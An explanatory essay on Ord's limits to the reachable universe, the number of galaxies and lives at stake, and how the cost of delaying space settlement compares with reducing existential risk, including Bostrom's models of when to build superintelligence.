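A photon is enough to affect a galaxy, but settling one requires a craft that still works after millions or billions of years, can stop, and can build something useful on arrival. Ord therefore suggests that the limit on a civilisation's size may be a smaller "settleable universe", whose radius is set by the speed of the fastest craft that can do all this.

Light would take an infinite time to reach the edge of the affectable universe, but most galaxies are well inside it. Ord calculates that light could reach half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. A craft travelling at any constant fraction of light speed would reach the same shares of the galaxies within its own, smaller range in the same times. Many of today's stars will have burnt out before the travellers arrive, but the smallest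 will still be shining and new ones will still be forming. Coasting probes would take longer, and those aimed at the edge of their range would never quite reach it.

Travelling at the speed of light, we could reach and return from only around 2 billion galaxies by Ord's count. The limit for a return journey is half the affectable radius, so it encloses an eighth of the volume.

Slower craft could return from fewer galaxies still. At a constant 50% of light speed, a craft could return from at most about 4.1 billion light years away, a range that includes roughly 300 million galaxies. A crew that only wanted to send back a radio message could go further, because the message would travel at the speed of light. For a craft travelling at a fraction F of light speed, the limit for sending a message home is F/(1+F) of the affectable radius. At half the speed of light, this is a third of the radius,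 or 5.5 billion light years, and includes about 740 million galaxies.

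## What the figure implies for humanity's potential and for delay

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses the affectable universe as a limit on humanity's potential, meaning everything our descendants could achieve if things went well. He calls an event that destroys this potential an existential catastrophe. It could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia in which civilisation survives but has little or no value.

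The limit is what physics allows, which may be far more than anyone ever achieves. Ord makes the same point about our galaxy in Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*. Travellers who could cross seven light years at a time could reach almost every star in the Milky Way, and he calls this an "upper bound" on what we might achieve. A catastrophe would take away our chance of reaching such a limit, so the size of the loss depends on how likely we were to reach it.

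### From stars to lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to count the lives at stake. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that a civilisation could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷:

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time

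On this estimate, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. Bostrom's more cautious estimate, which assumes people have biological bodies and each star could support 10 billion of them, is still a loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives per second.

The affectable universe has at least 100 million times as many stars as Bostrom's supercluster, if Ord's minimum of 10²¹ is right. Other estimates of the stars within reach are below this minimum. A 2020 chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn gives 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10²⁰, close to the 5 × 10²⁰ that follows from Kipping's density of stars. The lowest figure is plausible for slow travel. At half the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes could reach 116 million galaxies, which would contain about 3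 × 10¹⁸ stars if each had 30 billion.

The number of lives depends much more on the kind of minds than on the number of galaxies. According to the same wiki entry, the stars in the 2020 estimate could support about 10³⁵ biological humans or 10⁵⁸ digital minds. These totals differ by a factor of 10²³, while the count of galaxies is uncertain by a factor of about three.

### How much of it a civilisation could use

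The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by the power available to them, with levels for a planet, a star and a galaxy. Others tried to add a fourth level for "the universe". Ord objects that nobody could settle the whole universe, or even the observable part, so he makes the affectable universe the fourth level. He also adds a level for the earliest civilisation, using Mesopotamia when writing began.

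| Level | Size of civilisation | Power (watts) | Increase from the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| K0 | Initial | 10⁸ | |
| K1 | Planetary | 2 × 10¹⁷ | About 1 billion times |
| K2 | Stellar | 4 × 10²⁶ | About 1 billion times |
| K3 | Galactic | 4 × 10³⁷ | About 100 billion times |
| K4 | Ultimate | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | About 1 billion times |

Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, which Ord places at K0.55, a little over halfway from K0 to K1 on a logarithmic scale.

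The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, but the top level is a billion times the output of the Milky Way, so the average galaxy in Ord's count must be about a twentieth as bright as ours.

Starlight is a tiny part of the energy in the affectable universe. Ord puts the total at the equivalent of about 10⁵³ kilograms, of which 69% is dark energy. Dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98% of the matter, and we have little idea how to use either. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. If a civilisation dropped matter into black holes instead, 5.7% of the mass would turn into light, at least 57 times as much as stars release.

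K4 could therefore be far below or far above what an advanced civilisation would use. This affects Bostrom's argument, which begins with suns "heating empty rooms" while nobody uses their energy. If a civilisation could one day release a reasonable share of the energy in ordinary matter, the starlight that escaped before it arrived would be a negligible loss.

### What a year of delay costs

Galaxies that move out of reach are a separate loss, and no technology could recover them. The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year per year, and the volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion:

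yearly loss = 3 × 1/16.5 billion = 1 part in 5.5 billion

About three galaxies move out of reach each year, a share of the 20 billion that Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. If each galaxy has 30 billion stars, that is roughly 3,000 stars a second. These are averages, because whole groups and clusters move out of reach together.

| Delay before setting out | Share lost | Galaxies still in reach (20 billion today) |
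|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 19.996 billion |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 19.96 billion |
| 100 million years | 2% | 19.6 billion |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 16 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 4 billion |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | 55 |

Ord's percentages are rough, and his constants give a loss closer to 17% after a billion years. The percentages are nearly the same for any constant speed above 2% of light speed. Slower craft can reach fewer galaxies at first but lose them at the same proportional rate. The last row is the main exception, since craft limited to 2% of light speed could no longer leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years.

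*The Precipice* rejects a "grand strategy of haste" on the grounds that the proportion of galaxies lost matters more than the number. A year's delay would be worth it if it improved either our chance of surviving until launch or what we did with each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. Ord also gives the example of faster spacecraft. By the cube rule, a speed increase of only one part in 15 billion would make up for the year.

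### Safety or speed

Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should prioritise safety over speed, even though by his figures settling the supercluster one second earlier would add about 10²⁹ lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions could plausibly change the start date of settlement by only years or decades. By his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that people now often use Bostrom's title for the loss from failing to expand at all, though it originally referred to the loss from delay.

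Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Reducing this risk by one percentage point would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 83.3% to 84.3%, a relative gain of 1.2%. A century's delay would lose about 2 in every 100 million reachable galaxies. The gain is about 600,000 times the loss, so a delay would have to last about 60 million years to cancel it out.

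The one-in-six estimate is Ord's own judgement, but the comparison hardly depends on it. If the risk were one in a hundred, removing it would still raise the chance of success by 1%, a gain 500,000 times as large as the loss from the delay.

Receding galaxies are probably the smallest cost of waiting. If a civilisation faced even a one-in-a-million risk of destruction per century while it waited, that risk would cost it 50 times as much as the expansion of space. For someone who cares only about the expected number of galaxies, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as

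yearly gain in the chance of success > yearly risk while waiting + 1/5 billion

where the gain is relative to the present chance. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a similar trade-off in a 2021 model by Binder. The model concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and weighs the one-off risk of creating it against the other risks that build up in the meantime. The best time to act is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

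The rate at which galaxies recede means that we could wait without losing much, but waiting might not make us safer. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner in which humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve our long-run chances, even if it increased the risk in the short term.

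### Discounting and the value of more galaxies

The comparison gives benefits the same weight however far in the future they come. If we discounted them by 0.1% a year, a century's delay would cost almost 10% of their value, and a one-point reduction in risk would no longer justify the delay. The break-even rate is about 0.012% a year. Bostrom writes that "some degree" of discounting would leave the loss from delay enormous, but even a very low rate would make distant galaxies irrelevant. At 0.1% a year, a benefit 100,000 years from now would have about 10⁻⁴³ of its present weight, and light takes millions of years to reach most other galaxies.

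We have also assumed that value is proportional to the number of galaxies. This makes sense if value lies in separate lives that count equally wherever they are. Bostrom allows that some goods, such as diversity, may add less value as the population grows. In that case, losing a few galaxies would matter even less, which would strengthen the argument against haste. But the difference between settling one galaxy and 20 billion would also matter less.

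Some projects would gain little from distant galaxies. Ord imagines a calculation shared among a billion galaxies, which would have to send their results to one place before they became isolated from each other. Computers could be far more efficient later, when space is colder, so a single galaxy that waited 500 billion years might do about as much computation as the billion galaxies combined.

### Other civilisations

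Ord's limits are for "an otherwise lifeless universe", but another civilisation may already have settled part of the region or be on its way. Bostrom gave this as a reason to use only the Virgo Supercluster in his estimate. The larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else will settle much of it before we arrive.

We can't rule out an expanding civilisation elsewhere by looking at the sky. Ord draws on work by physicist S. Jay Olson about how such a civilisation would appear from a distance. If it spread at half the speed of light, it would already be halfway to Earth when its first light reached us, and at 90% of light speed it would have covered 90% of the distance. It could also hide by delaying visible activity in each galaxy it settled until the light could no longer reveal it to anyone outside its final territory.

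Competition would increase the loss from delay. If we and a rival both expanded at close to light speed and stopped where we met, each year we waited would move the meeting point about half a light year towards us. If rivals on all sides left us a region 1 billion light years in radius, we would lose very roughly 2 parts in a billion of it for each year of delay, about ten times Ord's rate. The loss from a century's delay would still be tens of thousands of times smaller than the loss from one percentage point of risk.

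If we went extinct but other civilisations settled the same galaxies and lived well there, the loss would be only the difference in value between their future and ours. Ord suggests that meeting aliens might also change our aims, from filling a barren universe with life to looking after the life we found or exchanging ideas.

### Whether our influence would last

Surviving this century would be worth billions of galaxies only if civilisation also survived later centuries. If existential risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would last about 500 more years on average, which is not long enough to reach even the nearest large galaxy. Ord's strategy is to bring the risk down to a low level and keep it there, which he calls "existential security". A "Long Reflection" on what kind of future to aim for would follow. The argument for prioritising safety because of the distant galaxies therefore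 relies on the optimistic assumption that the present danger is temporary.

Spreading out would help humanity survive, because a disaster that destroyed one settlement could leave the others intact. But even if humanity survived, it might not achieve what we had hoped. Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift until something very different had replaced it, and he leaves open whether this would be for better or worse.

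Even a tiny yearly chance of losing our influence would add up. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance each year that later events would cancel the effects of what we do today, the chance of those effects lasting the 30 billion years needed to reach half of the galaxies in range would be about one in 10 trillion. Extinction is a partial exception because it is permanent. But preventing it now makes a lasting difference only if nothing else would have ended civilisation later.

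Very large numbers can hide these problems. If 10³⁵ future lives are at stake, an action that reduced the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10¹⁵ lives, over 100,000 times the number of people alive today. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or tell whether the action would reduce the risk or increase it. Bostrom writes that even "the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. This may be true in theory, but it helps us choose between actions only where we have evidence about their effects.

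### Whether the future would be good

Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because most people think lives today are worthwhile and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilisation able to provide good lives might not do so. If it spread misery instead, reaching more galaxies would make the outcome worse.

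MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, proposes improving the futures in which we survive, as a complement to preventing catastrophe. Another essay in the series, *How to make the future better*, discusses who should control resources in space. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system, and how they are divided could have very long-lasting effects. The essay suggests that we might want to delay widespread settlement to keep our options open.

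By Ord's figures, spending a century developing good rules for settlement would put almost none of the galaxies out of reach. The greater difficulty would be getting everyone to wait. The essay warns that a single country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by claiming resources within the solar system. Those resources include the Sun's total output, which is about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

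### People alive now

A review of *The Precipice* in Australian Book Review objects that Ord's argument could lead to the conclusion that we should abandon our present concerns, though it acknowledges that he denies this. But preventing extinction would be important even if we ignored the distant future. In 2003, Bostrom calculated that if humanity went extinct, the 6 billion or so people then alive would lose an average of 40 years of life each. On those figures, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 2.4 billion years of life.

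If future generations don't count, however, safety no longer has automatic priority over speed. Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway, so the absence of possible extra people is no loss. On this view, if nobody alive today could benefit from settling space, extinction would be a disaster on a similar scale to world poverty or disease. If new technology might keep some people alive today living long enough to benefit, they would have a reason to want it soon. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

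Bostrom's 2026 paper applies this reasoning to superintelligence. In its simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, but successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by preventing ageing. Creating it immediately would increase their life expectancy if

(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow.

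The model counts only the remaining years of people alive now, so the loss of distant galaxies does not affect the result. Bostrom leaves the analysis for all possible future generations to later work. He also notes that his 2003 argument can justify very long delays if they reduce existential risk. Replying in a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view.

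Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly supporting a faster pace, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The two Bostrom papers can support opposite policies because Bostrom counts different people in each. A 50-year delay would put about one in every 100 million reachable galaxies out of reach, but most of today's adults would die during that time.
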